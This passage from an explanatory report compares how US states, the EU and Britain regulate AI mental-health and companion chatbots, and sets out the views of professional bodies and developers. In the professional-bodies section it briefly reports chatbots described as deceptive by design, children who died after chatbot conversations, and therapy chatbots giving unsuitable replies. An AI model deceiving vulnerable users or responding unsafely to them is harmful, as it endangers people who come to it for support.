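The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars companies from offering AI that is "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. A general-purpose chatbot is not specifically programmed for this, so it can probably stay on the market as long as its provider does not present it as a therapist. Neither the Illinois act nor the Nevada one exempts FDA-authorised devices. A chatbot could therefore receive federal authorisation and still face a state ban, and a court might have to decide which law prevails.

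Utah allows AI therapy and regulates how companies sell it. The Utah Legislature's *Utah Code* (2025) requires a mental health chatbot to disclose that it is not human before anyone uses it, and bars companies from using what people tell it to choose the advertisements those people see. According to AGORA's *Utah HB 452 (Artificial Intelligence Amendments 2025)* (2025), a company that writes and follows a detailed safety policy gains a legal defence. The National Law Review explains that the law applies if a reasonable person would believe the chatbot can provide therapy. A disclaimer in small print may therefore not be enough to avoid the law.

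California and New York regulate AI companions, whether or not anyone calls them therapeutic. Operators must have a procedure for detecting or responding to suicidal thoughts, which includes referring the user to a crisis service. California also requires operators to send reminders every three hours to users they know are minors and, from July 2027, to report annually to the state on crisis referrals. Its definition of a companion covers chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs, which could include some general-purpose products. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that such products can serve as companions even though companies do not market them that way.

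These laws are hard to judge because there has been little enforcement. Illinois's licensing department can investigate any suspected violation, but no fine under the act appears to be public.

### The European Union and Britain

The maker's intended purpose also decides whether software is a medical device in the European Union. If it is, and it informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, it falls into class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess it before sale. For example, official guidance places software that assesses a patient's depression and adapts the therapy accordingly in class III, the highest class. An LLM therapist that did both could therefore need far more evidence than a wellness app with similar conversations.

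The EU's AI Act also covers products outside the medical device rules. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability, in ways likely to cause significant harm. Since August 2026 chatbot providers have had to make sure people know they are talking to AI, unless it is obvious. Stricter duties for AI in medical devices have not yet taken effect.

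Britain has kept an older classification system, under which makers of many low-risk apps can certify themselves. Under 2025 guidance from its device regulator, whether mental health software counts as a medical device depends on both its stated purpose and what it does, so an app that only displays information about depression is unlikely to qualify. Limbic was the first company to have a mental health AI product certified as class IIa in Britain, according to Fierce Healthcare. NICE advises the health service separately, and it can decline to recommend a certified product.

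### What professional bodies and developers want

In November 2025, the American Psychological Association (APA) issued a health advisory warning that general-purpose chatbots and wellness apps lacked the evidence and regulation needed to ensure users' safety. The APA said people should not use either as a substitute for a qualified professional. It asked for randomised trials, better data protection and a ban on chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. Mitch Prinstein, the APA's senior science adviser, told News From The States that he had met families whose children died after conversations with chatbots, and he called some of the chatbots deceptive by design.

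Social workers in Illinois backed the state's ban. Kyle Hillman of their professional association, quoted by the state's licensing department, IDFPR (2025), called it a win for public protection and professional integrity. Therapists have a financial interest in keeping software out of their work, and developers have the opposite interest, but this does not make either side's argument wrong.

Developers and professional bodies agree that a chatbot should not pretend to be human. They disagree mainly about products that make no medical claims. The APA wants safeguards for these because people use them for therapy anyway. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents device makers and AI companies among others, supports the FDA's two scales but wants the agency not to regulate software outside the legal definition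 of a device. It warns that badly judged rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment. Harper argues that existing rules predate generative AI, and he favours the selective enforcement that benefits Limbic.

### Whether strict rules protect people

After Illinois passed its ban, Slingshot AI blocked Ash there and showed would-be users a message urging them to complain to their legislators. The message argued that the law had banned apps like Ash but left unregulated chatbots free to operate. The company has an obvious interest in this argument, but the wording of the Nevada law supports it. A product built for therapy, with clinicians' advice and a crisis banner, is easier to ban than a general-purpose chatbot that will hold much the same conversation on request. *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear*, from the Reason Foundation, a think tank that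 generally opposes regulation, adds that such bans could deny people a safe and effective treatment.

How much users lose from a ban depends on whether the product was better than what they use instead. Ash was more cautious than GPT-5.2 about suicide in Slingshot's own test. But ChatMind reduced depression no more than ChatGPT did, and the therapy and support chatbots that Moore and colleagues tested often gave unsuitable replies. Banning those chatbots might do users little harm, or even some good.

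Looser rules allow companies to keep selling chatbots for mental health support, but they put careful companies at a disadvantage, because a competitor can call its product a wellness app and avoid the cost of a trial. Woebot Health cited regulatory difficulties when it closed its app, but these did not stop companies from offering general-purpose chatbots. Stricter medical device rules would give companies more reason to avoid them unless regulators also set minimum standards for products those rules do not cover. California's crisis rules try to set such standards, but they deal only with emergencies and do not require a company to show that its chatbot helps anyone.

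No published study seems to have measured either effect. Researchers could compare chatbot use, therapy appointments and crisis contacts in Illinois and neighbouring states before and after August 2025. Trials of therapy chatbots would be harder to run in Illinois because the act has no exception for research. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would add one for clinical studies at academic medical centres.
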